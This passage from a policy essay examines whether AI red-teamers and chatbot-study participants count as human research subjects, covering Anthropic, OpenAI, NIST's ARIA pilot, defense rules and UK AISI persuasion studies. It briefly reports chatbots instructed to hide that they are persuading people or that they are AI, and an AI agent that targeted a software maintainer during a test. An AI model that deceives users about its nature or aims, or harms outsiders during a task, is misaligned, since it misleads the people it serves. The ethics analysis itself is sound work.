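| Record | What it describes | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's replies, scored by software for harm | The model | Comparing models |
| The worker's choice of the more harmful reply | Mainly the replies | Training a model to recognize harm |
| The worker's rating of their own success | The model, as the worker saw it | Comparing models |
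| The worker's plan, scored for harmful intent | The worker | Statistical control |
| An estimate of each worker's skill | The worker | Statistical control and a published chart |
| Gender, sexual orientation, age, ethnicity, education and disability | The worker | Describing the group |
| Ratings of ten feelings | The reviewers of conversations | Monitoring well-being |

Anthropic used random assignment, as clinical trials do, but it was comparing the chatbots. If it had kept only the first three kinds of record, the workers would mostly have been supplying data about models, and they probably would not have counted as human subjects under the from/about test.

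It is harder to argue that the skill estimates fall outside the rule. Ganguli and colleagues calculated how good each person was at eliciting harmful replies, and reported that some were particularly effective and others were not. They did this mainly to check that differences between workers had not distorted the comparison of models, but an analysis of people counts under the rule even when it isn't the main finding. The demographic survey is a clearer case, because Anthropic used the 115 respondents' answers to judge how well the workforce represented the American population. The survey was anonymous, so nobody could link the answers to the attacks.

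If a federal grant had funded the exercise, the workers would probably have counted as human subjects. The survey alone would have been exempt. The attacks would have been hard to classify as a benign behavioral intervention, because the task was to elicit offensive material and 60 hours is not brief. An IRB would therefore probably have had to review the plan. If Anthropic had dropped the survey and the skill estimates, the case for review would have been much weaker, even if the workers had exactly the same conversations.

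Anthropic also released the attacks for further analysis, with an arbitrary number in place of each worker's name. Another team could therefore study individual attackers' habits without contacting them, which is the gap that worried Kaushik and his coauthors.

### The product-testing argument

The argument against treating red-teaming as human subjects research is that a company is testing its own product for faults, and the testers are doing a job. A carmaker does not ask an ethics committee to approve its use of test drivers. Some of the Anthropic exercise fits this description well. Nearly half of the attacks went to a single model because Anthropic needed the workers' choices to train the scoring software behind its safer models.

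The argument about jobs is weak, because the definition of a human subject makes no exception for employees or contractors, and most of these workers were strangers who had picked up a task on a platform. IRBs do consider employment, but mainly because it can put pressure on people to take part.

The part about faults in a product is stronger, but it doesn't describe everything Anthropic did. The company compared twelve combinations of model size and design, including a baseline with no explicit safety measure, to learn how the difficulty of attacking a model changes with scale. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other designs showed no clear trend. This finding is about ways of building language models, and a company that only wanted to patch one chatbot would not have needed the baseline. Anthropic also told the workers in their instructions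 that the data would serve research to make "other AI models less harmful". The exercise was meant from the start both to find faults in a product and to learn about language models more generally, which is enough for it to count as research under the Common Rule.

Some people had made a version of the product-testing argument, saying that collecting data only to train or validate an algorithm is not designed to produce generalizable knowledge. SACHRP called this argument sound if the algorithm will only ever run on the original dataset, but not if its builders intend it for a broader community or for data not yet collected. The committee compared AI tools to diagnostic devices, which developers have to try on a sample of people before everyone else can use them.

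Taken literally, this would turn almost all testing of commercial chatbots into research, since developers build chatbots to answer new prompts. Pratt's example of the chatbot for learning French has the same flaw. The comparison with diagnostics also doesn't fit red-teamers well. People in a trial of a diagnostic test provide their own blood or scans, and the result is about their health. A red-teamer is more like a technician who tries to make the device fail. So even someone who accepts the committee's view of what counts as research must still ask whether red-teamers are human subjects.

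### Outside experts and the question of publication

OpenAI's work with outside specialists is closer to pure product testing and helps show how much publication matters. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that began with the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. OpenAI recruits specialists in fields such as medicine, law or regional politics and gives them access to a model, often before its release. The testers document their prompts, the model's responses, how serious each problem is and sometimes how they judged that.

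Testing revealed that GPT-4o, a model that can speak, sometimes imitated the user's voice when replying. OpenAI used the testers' data to build safeguards and an automatic check that the model was using the approved voice. It then described the problem in the model's system card, the report a company publishes about a new model.

Both companies published their results, so publication doesn't distinguish the two exercises. The voice problem was a fault in one product, while Anthropic's comparison of model sizes was about language models in general. Publication is stronger evidence of purpose when the team planned it before recruiting anyone, as Anthropic apparently did. A policy like Loyola's, which gives publication more weight than the Common Rule does, could cover both exercises.

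OpenAI's experts also look more like colleagues than subjects. Ahmad and colleagues list the risk that red-teamers, who often have their own research or business interests, could gain an unfair advantage from early access to a model, which is rarely a worry with research subjects. Red-teamers' status is less clear when a company chooses them for their personal background as well as their expertise. OpenAI considers gender, age, location and language when it puts a team together, and an expert it asks to react as a member of a particular group is partly a sample of that group.

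Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that thinking like an adversary and handling harmful content can cause psychological harm, especially to members of marginalized groups. They call mental health resources, fair compensation and informed consent "crucial". These protections are familiar from research ethics, but Ahmad and colleagues don't say who should check that red-teamers receive them. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues write in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that AI companies compensate some outside experts with prestige, job opportunities or free use of their models instead of money.

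### Studies of the attackers themselves

Under the from/about test, people become human subjects when researchers compare ways of instructing them to red-team. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, but avoided the issue by using AI agents as the attackers. They took five sets of instructions that organizations had written for people, including Anthropic's from 2022, rewrote them into 45 versions, and ran 22,500 attacks. Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included examples, compared with 14.4 percent when they didn't. They succeeded 15.1 percent of the time when the instructions defined harm, compared with 18.7 percent when they didn't.

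Their ethics statement says that the work had no human subjects and so raised no concerns about participants' consent, pay or exposure. They also treat this as a limitation and hope that studies with people will follow. Using AI attackers didn't remove all human exposure, because the researchers read some of the output themselves, including stories of murder, abuse and self-harm.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, did study people. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans regard this group as inferior to graduates of prestigious universities in the capital, and the researchers asked participants to elicit that prejudice from language models. Before and after the session, participants completed questionnaires on mood, self-esteem, feelings about their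 group and awareness of stigma. The session lasted at least two hours and paid $38. Of the 117 people who had expressed interest, the researchers excluded seven who showed certain symptoms of trauma and gave them information about counseling.

The participants used their experience of discrimination to find biases. They reported stress and negative thoughts about their own group, but also a sense of empowerment from protecting others. The red-teamers clearly fit the Common Rule's definition of human subjects, whether or not the rule applied to this Korean study. Their task was similar to that of Anthropic's workers, but Kim and colleagues set out to measure how the task affected them.

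In conventional cybersecurity, researchers who study attackers already treat them as human subjects. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025) describes experiments in which 19 or 20 skilled hackers at a time spent two eight-hour days breaking into a simulated company network. The researchers logged their keystrokes, gathered demographic and psychological data, and call the work human-subjects experiments. A similar study, *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense* (2025), had approval from the IRB of a Florida research institute. Its participants gave informed consent and could withdraw at any time. AI companies that want to learn which people make good red-teamers, and why, could follow the same procedure.

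### How much harm red-teaming does

There is some worrying evidence that red-teaming causes psychological harm, but Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical research. They cite one study in which red-teamers, content moderators and data labelers faced similar psychological difficulties. They argue that red-teaming adds another difficulty, because red-teamers have to imagine being a harasser or a trafficker and act the part, while moderators only see what others have made. People who repeatedly do things that violate their own moral code, even when pretending, may come to feel guilty or think less of themselves, which psychologists call moral injury.

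Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, report that red-teamers have described guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. Their direct evidence comes mainly from press accounts and one interview study, in which people who were better at red-teaming felt worse about themselves. The rest of the argument relies on comparisons with other jobs, such as acting and war photography, and on experiments with simulated people. In one experiment, researchers repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience study in virtual reality, asking participants to give electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. Participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew nobody was being hurt. The effect was weaker but still present when the learner communicated only by text.

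This evidence makes harm plausible but does not show how common it is. People who are doing badly may be more or less willing than others to talk to an interviewer or a journalist, and nobody knows how many red-teamers have no trouble at all. The two papers are also not fully independent, because Jina Suh of Microsoft Research is an author of both.

The evidence for Anthropic's more positive result is no stronger. Ganguli and colleagues write that red-teamers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions, and Pendse and colleagues accept that they felt positively about it. But the mood figures in the Ganguli paper come from people who reviewed the conversations afterwards. Fifteen reviewers returned 49 optional questionnaires, with average ratings of 0.31 for feeling upset and 1.73 for feeling attentive on a scale from 0 to 4. Some may also have been Upwork attackers, but the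 questions were about reviewing. Reviewers could use a preview to skip upsetting conversations, shared a Slack channel and were paid by the hour. The Mechanical Turk workers, who made up most of the attackers, had less contact with the team, and the paper reports no measurements of their mood beyond a general reference to surveys and informal feedback.

The problem may get worse for those who remain in the work. *Locating Risk* (2025) describes AI taking over routine labeling in crowd work and leaving people with more of the sensitive tasks, including simulated abuse. Pendse and colleagues expect something similar in red-teaming, because automated attackers may cover familiar kinds of harm and leave the strangest and most disturbing ones to humans.

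### Workplace safety or research ethics

Pendse and colleagues treat red-teamers' mental health as a workplace safety issue. They compare support for red-teamers to the protective clothing that employers give firefighters, and argue that the employer should identify the hazard and guard against it. Kaushik and his coauthors similarly treat the protection of crowdworkers who are not human subjects as a workplace safety issue.

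There is a good case that employment law suits red-teaming better than IRB review does. The work causes the same harm whether or not anyone analyzes the worker's skill or publishes a paper. An IRB approves a particular study, while an employer's responsibility lasts as long as the job. Employment law also covers private companies that the Common Rule doesn't. It has already been of some use to content moderators, who have sued their employers over psychological injuries. According to Gillespie and colleagues, those suits were helped by the standard American psychiatric manual, which includes repeated exposure to traumatic material at work among its criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder.

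But many red-teamers aren't employees. Gillespie and colleagues warn that protections become harder to assert when companies outsource the work, often overseas. Pendse and colleagues add that contractors often lack health benefits, and that confidentiality agreements and insecure contracts discourage them from complaining. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) finds that research on supporting workers concentrates on full-time moderators with formal contracts, although crowdworkers increasingly do similar work with little or no warning. Employment protections are least likely to cover workers like the 307 people Anthropic hired through Mechanical Turk.

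Red-teamers with regular jobs can also lack protections that research subjects have. Gillespie and colleagues note that employees may not be able to refuse a red-teaming request, whereas a research subject can stop at any time without penalty. Red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said that their organizations failed to acknowledge the psychological toll of the work. One described a once mostly male team that tested for AI-generated pornography. Men who expressed discomfort moved to other work or left, and managers replaced them with women until women did all of the testing. An IRB must consider whether subjects are selected fairly, and would have had reason to question this arrangement.

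Companies could adopt useful parts of research ethics without classifying red-teaming as research. They could let red-teamers decline a topic or stop without losing pay, and have someone outside the project review the plan. Pendse and colleagues also propose a professional body for red-teamers across companies, modeled on the American actors' union, that could bargain for recovery time and help contractors get health insurance. They also suggest regular contact with other red-teamers. In one study they cite of content moderators, talking to colleagues was associated with lower distress, while using mental health services was not.

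None of this would help volunteers much. At the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023, more than 2,000 people tried to make leading language models produce harmful content, in an event open to novices and even children. Gillespie and colleagues criticize organizers who conclude that such an event was safe because nobody used the on-call therapists. They argue that people who need help often don't ask for it.

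## NIST's tests of AI applications with red-teamers and ordinary users

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal measurement laboratory in the Department of Commerce, so its research on people falls under that department's copy of the Common Rule (15 CFR part 27). Unlike Anthropic, NIST cannot avoid the rule by funding its own tests. In the fall of 2024, it piloted a program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), in which some people attacked chatbots and others just used them.

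### Spoilers, recipes and travel plans

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organizations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The applications were chatbots built for at least one of three tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals around someone's diet and allergies, and planning trips without inventing facts. Each task stood in for a more serious risk. For example, the *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, June 2024) uses plot spoilers to represent restricted information such as knowledge of dangerous biological materials.

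NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, an engineer ran scripted prompts, such as a request for July 4th hamburgers that took account of a nut allergy. In red-teaming, people tried to make the chatbots break their limits. In field testing, people used the chatbots as they might at home, starting with a "free play" session on any topic they liked.

NIST worked with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes AI evaluations, and opened the red-teaming event to any US resident aged 18 or over. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. NIST planned to draw the field testers from volunteers in the federal government. Seven annotators judged 508 dialogues from the three levels of testing. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of three of the applications, used questionnaire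 answers from 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers.

### Why NIST could not call it product testing

NIST had given up the product-testing argument before the pilot began. In a May 2024 FAQ, it called ARIA a research effort and wrote that, as a neutral party, it does not conduct product testing (NIST, 2024). The August version of *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) adds that ARIA "is not for reporting, oversight or certification purposes". ARIA's purpose was to develop methods that anyone could use to measure the risks of AI, which is a clear case of seeking generalizable knowledge.

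Although the general aim was the main one, the companies also got something very like a product test. NIST told them that they could learn what was wrong with their applications, fix it and resubmit.

Anne Andrews, who directs NIST's Research Protections Office, writes in her slides, *NIST Human Research Protections Program*: "At NIST, we default to an activity is research". She presents this as her own view, not official policy. The default makes sense for a laboratory that mainly does testing and evaluation, since the Common Rule's definition of research explicitly includes both. Under this default, a NIST scientist would have to explain why a test doesn't need ethical review, whereas at a technology company someone usually has to explain why it does.

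Even under the default, some NIST research involves no human subjects, such as when a scientist sends a thousand scripted prompts to a chatbot.

### What NIST promised about approval

NIST's director set up an IRB to review all of the agency's own human subjects research, according to NIST's *Human Research Protections Program (HRPP)*. The Research Protections Office runs the wider program that includes the board. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) made the strongest public commitment on ARIA in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*. They wrote that "all tests with users" would follow standard human subject protocols and receive the office's approval before NIST enrolled anyone. They describe red-teamers as a type of user, so the commitment covers both red-teaming and field testing.

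This commitment doesn't show that the office approved the red-teaming before 457 members of the public signed up for it. The commitment appears in a design document dated December 20, 2024, and NIST had scheduled the pilot's testing to end on October 30. In its June and August plans, NIST had promised the office's approval only for field testing. The August plan counts "AI red teaming sessions" separately from "human subjects carrying out field testing tasks."

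A little evidence suggests that the office had dealt with both groups. Greenberg and colleagues mention the field testers and the red-teamers in the same sentence, with a footnote that refers questions about protecting human subjects to NIST's protections program. But NIST's orientation slides for the red-teamers, *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation*, cover tactics such as fill-in-the-blank prompts and don't mention consent or ethical review. Kennedy and colleagues don't mention review either. These omissions don't prove much, because NIST could have handled consent when people enrolled, and the Kennedy paper is only a few pages long.

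NIST's commitments to get approval also don't make clear how it classified each level, because "approval" could loosely mean that the office found no human subjects, declared the level exempt, or sent it to the IRB for full approval. The questionnaires, however, give a good idea of what each classification should have been.

### What the testers revealed about themselves

NIST (2025) published both questionnaires in the pilot's report. Field testers judged the chatbot by rating whether its information was helpful, accurate and complete. They also reported their own attitudes and intentions by rating how much they agreed with the statement "I trust the application" and how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, watch the show or take the trip.

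Red-teamers reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. They rated their effort from 1 to 5, said whether they had started with a strategy, described it and explained any changes. The number of successful attacks is mainly information about the chatbot. Effort ratings are harder to classify as information about the chatbot or the red-teamer, because a beginner and an expert would rate the same chatbot differently. A description of someone's strategy shows how that person thinks, although NIST could also treat it simply as a record of which prompts work.

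NIST's published example scores leave out the more personal answers. They use five of the field testers' ratings, all about the chatbot's performance, and two of the red-teamers' answers, about the number of successful attacks and the relevance of the replies. NIST converted these to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean more risk. Based on the field testers' answers, the television application scored 5.00 and the travel application 1.67. If NIST had collected only these answers, it could have used the from/about test that Kaushik and colleagues propose to argue that it was collecting information from the testers rather than about them.

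But NIST wanted to learn more than that from field testing. In the August plan, Schwartz and colleagues wanted to compare what trained assessors found in a dialogue with what the tester had noticed. Suppose a chatbot invents a flight time and the tester rates the answer as accurate. The gap between the tester's rating and the assessor's measures how easily people are misled, which is a finding about people. The plan also included testers' demographic details and earlier experience with AI, and the June draft had also included personality characteristics. The field testers were clearly human subjects, and NIST called them subjects.

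The red-teamers were probably human subjects too, because the research was partly about them. Kennedy and colleagues wanted to assess the benefits of a large and varied red team, and to compare a short in-person event with a longer online one. The organizers also scored the red-teamers individually and picked the team for a later in-person event from the 30 highest scorers, though that alone could be ordinary recruitment.

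| Part of the pilot | People involved | Information about them | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Engineer running scripts | None | No human subjects |
| Red-teaming | Members of the public | Effort, strategy, individual scores | Probably human subjects, probably exempt |
| Field testing | Federal volunteers | Trust, intentions, demographics | Human subjects, probably exempt |
| Annotation | Seven trained annotators | None needed for the scores | No human subjects |

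The annotators worked from written criteria and had instructions to stay impartial, so they were doing part of the research team's job.

### Why the pilot was probably exempt

The questionnaires fit the exemption for surveys, and the chatbot sessions fit the one for benign behavioral interventions quite well. Anthropic's workers had to draw out abuse and dangerous instructions, whereas NIST's red-teamers had to get a chatbot to reveal who dies at the end of a television series or suggest a train from San Diego to Honolulu. Few people are likely to find this offensive or suffer lasting harm from it. NIST chose these stand-ins for real risks so that it could repeat the tests and compare applications, but they also spared testers the kind of content that makes red-teaming difficult to exempt. The drawback is that a chatbot's behavior with spoilers may not predict its behavior with pathogens,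 and NIST acknowledged that it still had to establish how well the stand-ins worked.

Privacy is the weaker point. NIST asked field testers to give the meal planner their dietary restrictions, which can reveal an illness or a religion. In the June draft, it also expected them to give the travel planner their home location. In free play, they could type anything. The prompts left NIST's systems to reach the companies' models over the internet, and NIST intended to release the dialogues publicly after anonymizing them. If the records could identify testers and disclosure could harm them, an exemption would have required a limited IRB review.

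Andrews' slides contain weak evidence that the field testing was exempt. Her office planned to fund a study in fiscal year 2025 of whether people could understand the "information sheet" for ARIA's field testers, to improve consent materials for later AI research. Researchers often use an information sheet in exempt studies, where they don't need a signed consent form, but an IRB can also waive signatures in a study that isn't exempt.

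The study also shows how closely the office works with the people it oversees. Andrews lists an article she wrote with staff of the laboratory that runs ARIA, on lessons for AI from past abuses of human subjects. One coauthor, Kristen Greene, also helped write the ARIA plans. Such collaboration probably produces better consent forms than a distant committee would, but it also means that the reviewers are the researchers' colleagues. The IRB reports to NIST's associate director for laboratory programs. The Common Rule allows both, but the associate director cannot overrule the IRB if it rejects a study.

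### Outside work that NIST pays for

NIST requires grant applicants to list, task by task, everything they believe to be human subjects research, including any that is exempt. The heading of the relevant clause in its funding terms ends with "Including Software Testing", so applicants have little reason to assume that testing a chatbot on people falls outside it.

If the company with 200 attackers wins a NIST grant and describes its red-teaming as product testing, NIST can ask for a written justification and a copy of any IRB decision. It then decides for itself whether the task is research. It treats a claim that a study has no human subjects in much the same way. If the company believes the work is exempt but has no IRB, NIST can ask for the study plan and decide whether an exemption applies. This review goes beyond the federal minimum.

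If the work isn't exempt, or if its exemption depends on limited review, the company needs a federalwide assurance and approval from a registered IRB. It can't use NIST's board, which does not serve grant recipients. The Research Protections Office then checks the outside board's work, including its assessment of the study's risk, and reviews later changes to the plan. The research may not start until NIST's grants officer issues an award that explicitly authorizes it.

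NIST had expected a full evaluation in the spring of 2025 and eventually wanted hundreds of red-teamers and thousands of field testers. The newest ARIA entry in NIST's publications search is a planning manual from September 2026 that sets out the elements of an ARIA-style evaluation. A company that follows the manual with its own money and testers can ask the same questions about trust and strategy without involving an IRB, but if NIST pays for the work, the company has to go through the steps above.

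### The exclusion for national security operations

Federal agencies can also take an activity outside the Common Rule under section 46.102(l)(4), which excludes from the definition of research "authorized operational activities (as determined by each agency)" that support intelligence, homeland security, defense or other national security missions. Much government testing of AI has some connection with national security, so a broad reading would leave little of that testing under the rule.

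The word "operational" rules out the broadest reading. If every activity that supported a security mission were excluded, the word would have no function. Andrews offers some practical signs for telling an operation from research:

- An operation has a very specific purpose, such as one tied to a court order or to something already under way. Research is more likely to involve a large suite of tests or products.
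- An operation is short or works to a deadline. Research takes longer, and its results "may be used later for operations".
- Investigators typically carry out an operation, and researchers carry out research.

The second sign is the most useful for AI. An agency could say that the results of almost any evaluation might one day help protect the country. By Andrews' standard, that possibility is typical of research and doesn't make the evaluation an operation.

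Andrews's examples of NIST's operational work are investigations of disasters, including the collapses of the World Trade Center and of Champlain Towers South, an apartment building in Florida. Congress authorized NIST to enter such sites and subpoena evidence. These investigations aren't national security missions, but they show what she means by an operation. Andrews adds that when NIST scientists later do research with operational data that may include information on people, her office reviews the study.

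ARIA itself could not plausibly use the exclusion. NIST called it research, opened it to the public and planned to publish the data.

### Testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is a more difficult case. Its work includes testing commercial models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. CAISI doesn't need the exclusion for automated tests, because they involve no human subjects.

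CAISI might also ask a few biologists to question an unreleased model about pathogens, so that officials know within a week or two whether it is dangerous. Such a test has a specific purpose and a deadline, and an agency could reasonably call it operational if someone with authority had ordered it for a security mission. Even then, the exclusion might be unnecessary, because the biologists would be giving their expert opinion of the model, much like OpenAI's outside specialists, and CAISI would not be studying them.

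The exclusion would make the most difference to a test that measures people, such as one that gives novices a difficult task with or without a chatbot's help. But it is least convincing there, because researchers would run the trial, the result would be a general finding about what chatbots let people do, and officials might use it much later or not at all. Keeping the findings secret would not make the exclusion more convincing.

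NIST's description of its work also makes a broad claim to the exclusion awkward. In slides for a webinar on AI agents, NIST (2026) lists "advancing research related to measurement and evaluation of agentic AI" among its current efforts, alongside a standards initiative in which CAISI takes part. If NIST presents its evaluations as research, it would need a good reason to call a similar evaluation an operation when it involves people.

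### Red-teaming at the Department of Defense

The Department of Defense has its own copy of the Common Rule, part 219 of title 32, and adds requirements in Instruction 3216.02. Under the instruction, superiors may not influence their subordinates' decisions about taking part in research, and a department official must check an outside institution's review before defense-funded work begins. With narrow exceptions, section 980 of title 10 forbids the department to spend its appropriations on research with a person as an "experimental subject" unless that person has first given informed consent. The instruction applies section 980 to studies whose main purpose is to measure the effect of what the researchers do to someone.

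Some defense red-teaming fits the exclusion easily. For example, a military unit might attack a planning tool for a few days to find its weaknesses before troops rely on it in a mission. That work is specific, urgent and part of an operation. But if the department gives 200 soldiers a chatbot that sometimes offers bad advice and measures how often they follow it, it is doing research on the soldiers. Section 980 would also apply to that experiment, so the soldiers would have to consent first.

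A long exercise to learn which attacks work on military chatbots in general falls somewhere between these two. It would be research by Andrews' signs, but a NIST official's slides don't bind the Department of Defense. The exclusion leaves the decision to each agency, so Commerce and Defense could classify the same exercise differently. An agency also faces less scrutiny if it classifies the exercise as operational than if it classifies it as research and waives the Common Rule. For a waiver, the agency must generally notify OHRP in advance and publish a notice with its reasons, but it doesn't have to do either when it decides that an activity is operational.

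## Experiments on people at the UK AI Security Institute

Britain has no equivalent of the Common Rule, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has more freedom than NIST to decide how its experiments on people are reviewed. AISI, the British government's body for testing advanced AI, was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its *Research Engineer* job advertisement lists "rigorous human–AI interaction studies" among typical projects. AISI researchers have used chatbots to change people's political opinions, keep them company for a month and persuade them to sign petitions. They report that a board or committee inside the government approved this work, but their papers give few details about the approval.

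### What applies in place of a Common Rule

By law, an ethics committee must approve clinical trials of medicines and intrusive research on adults who lack the mental capacity to consent. No general statute requires this approval for an experiment in which healthy adults talk to a chatbot. A government department that runs such an experiment must still obey data protection law, and its social researchers have professional guidance to follow. The department may take on further duties when it works with a university or a research funder.

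Data protection law applies to both companies and public bodies, whoever pays for the research. A department needs a legal basis for using personal data, must meet extra conditions if the data reveal political opinions, and must assess the risks beforehand if they are likely to be high. A regulator outside the department can investigate and impose fines. The law can also apply to public posts, which the Common Rule mostly doesn't cover because they are not private. But it mainly regulates how researchers use people's data rather than how they treat the people, so it offers little help to someone misled by a chatbot if the researchers keep only anonymous answers.

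For these purposes, AISI is part of a government department. In a privacy notice for job applicants, AISI (2024) described itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and named DSIT as the body legally responsible for applicants' data.

The Government Social Research profession, which includes many of the government's social researchers, publishes ethics guidance. The UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* adds advice on data and AI projects and describes itself as complementing regulatory guidance. Neither document has the force of a statute.

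Guidance of this kind can still lead to a proper review. For *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026), the research organization NatCen held workshops with a panel of citizens. NatCen's internal ethics committee reviews all its projects against the government guidance and the standards of the Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder. The committee noted how much time participants would have to give, and the researchers planned regular breaks and an outdoor activity. A University of Southampton committee separately approved the university team's plan to observe and record the panel.

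### Persuading people to sign real petitions

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots can get people to act as well as change their minds. They recruited British adults through Prolific and randomly assigned 8,412 in September 2025 and 10,317 in March 2026. Some people took part both times. About four-fifths talked to an AI model instructed to persuade them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, the welfare of pigs or asylum seekers' right to work. The rest discussed something neutral, such as recycling. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

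Participants could then sign the petition on a separate website by entering their name and email address and agreeing to receive updates from the campaign group. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change people's attitudes but the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures.

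Participants gave informed consent, earned about £12 an hour and were debriefed. The researchers did not store the names and addresses that people gave to the petition site. But they instructed the chatbots not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends both ethics board approval and a debriefing for trials that use deception. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues report approval only from AISI's Research Assurance Board, although several of them also held posts at Oxford, Stanford or the London School of Economics.

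People were debriefed after they had signed, too late for the debriefing to take their names off a petition. The reported effects imply that the two experiments added roughly 2,400 signatures to the petitions. Some petitions concerned government policy, so a government body was paying people to talk to chatbots that urged them to lobby the government. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the chatbots mostly prompted people to act on opinions they already held. Even so, a reviewer from outside the government might have asked whether a realistic copy of the petition page would have been enough for the experiments.

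### Asking people how they would unmask a chatbot

*REALITYTEST* (2026) tests whether AI models disclose that they are AI. To build it, AISI researchers surveyed 503 people in Britain and read 50 Reddit threads to learn when people become unsure whether they are talking to a machine. They then asked 784 people from 49 countries to imagine situations such as an online date or a customer service chat, and to type or say what they would ask next to find out. Only 31 percent of the 3,152 responses were direct questions about whether the other party was an AI. When the researchers put these direct questions to 17 text models, disclosure rates ranged from 8 to 92 percent. Instructing a model never to disclose that it was AI pushed the rate below 30 percent even for the best performers.

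This study was much milder for the participants. The consent form explained the task, offered £12 an hour, and said people could leave at any point by closing the browser and still receive part of the money. The researchers had little to reveal in a debriefing because participants knew the situations were imaginary.

The main risk was to privacy, since a voice recording can identify a speaker or help someone clone the voice. DSIT had set up a committee to review research with human participants, and it approved the study under what the researchers call a Responsible Research Framework. The committee considered data protection as well as ethics, including whether the study needed a formal assessment of its data risks. The researchers share the recordings only with people who submit a research proposal.

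The consent form doesn't match the data release very well. The researchers told participants in the form that any public data would be "aggregated in such a way that you cannot be identified", but the public dataset contains 1,956 individual typed responses, each with a code for the participant's session. The form also doesn't mention voice recordings. The practical harm is probably small, because hardly anyone could be identified from a question like "Are you a bot?", and the researchers withheld the demographic details. But a reviewer who compared the form with the data release plan should have noticed the difference. The form also lists the principal researcher as the contact for both informal concerns and formal complaints. Adding a contact outside the research team would have been an easy improvement.

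The Reddit users didn't consent, and the researchers published links to their threads, including one from a forum about adultery. The users would probably not count as human subjects under the Common Rule, because their posts were public. British data protection law could apply if a username or post identified a particular person.

### One committee or two

AISI researchers have described their internal review in different ways. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three online experiments in which people talked to language models, some of them trained to persuade. It names "a Research Assurance board" at AISI alongside committees at Oxford and MIT. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), on AI companionship, and *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*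 (2026) instead cite "a Responsible Research Process".

The board appears again in a larger persuasion project. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models compete against champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

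| Study | Internal review, as the authors describe it | Outside committee they name |
|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | A Research Assurance board | Oxford, MIT |
| *Neural steering vectors* | A Responsible Research Process | Oxford |
| *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions* | A Responsible Research Process | Bocconi |
| Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues | The Research Assurance Board | None |
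| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | The Research Assurance Board | Oxford |
| *REALITYTEST* | A DSIT committee using a Responsible Research Framework | None |

The two names probably refer to one body. AISI is part of DSIT, so a board at AISI is also a committee inside DSIT, and *REALITYTEST* switches to calling its committee "the board". Authors used both names in 2025 and again in 2026, so one didn't simply replace the other. The simplest explanation is that the Research Assurance Board follows a procedure called the Responsible Research Framework, and that authors sometimes name the board and sometimes the procedure. But the papers' wording doesn't rule out a second committee that covers all of DSIT.

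The board's power is less clear. The approval statements don't name its members, mention anyone from outside the government, or explain what happens if the board objects to a study. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, says research ethics committees can reject a proposal unless the researchers change it. The word "approved" suggests that AISI's board can do the same, but doesn't show whether its refusal would be final. The statements also give reference numbers for approvals from Oxford, MIT and Bocconi, but not for the internal approvals. A participant or journalist could use such a number to ask a committee about a particular decision.

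A committee for research with human participants ought to review uplift trials, which measure how well people do a task with and without an AI's help. It is less clear that expert red-teaming needs this review because, as in the United States, a specialist who looks for faults in a model may be more like a colleague than a participant. The six studies in the table don't resolve this question, because all of them took place online and none involved specialists testing a model for dangerous abilities. It is also unclear whether such a committee would consider people outside a study, such as the software maintainer whom an AI agent targeted during an AISI test in July 2026.

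### Chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories

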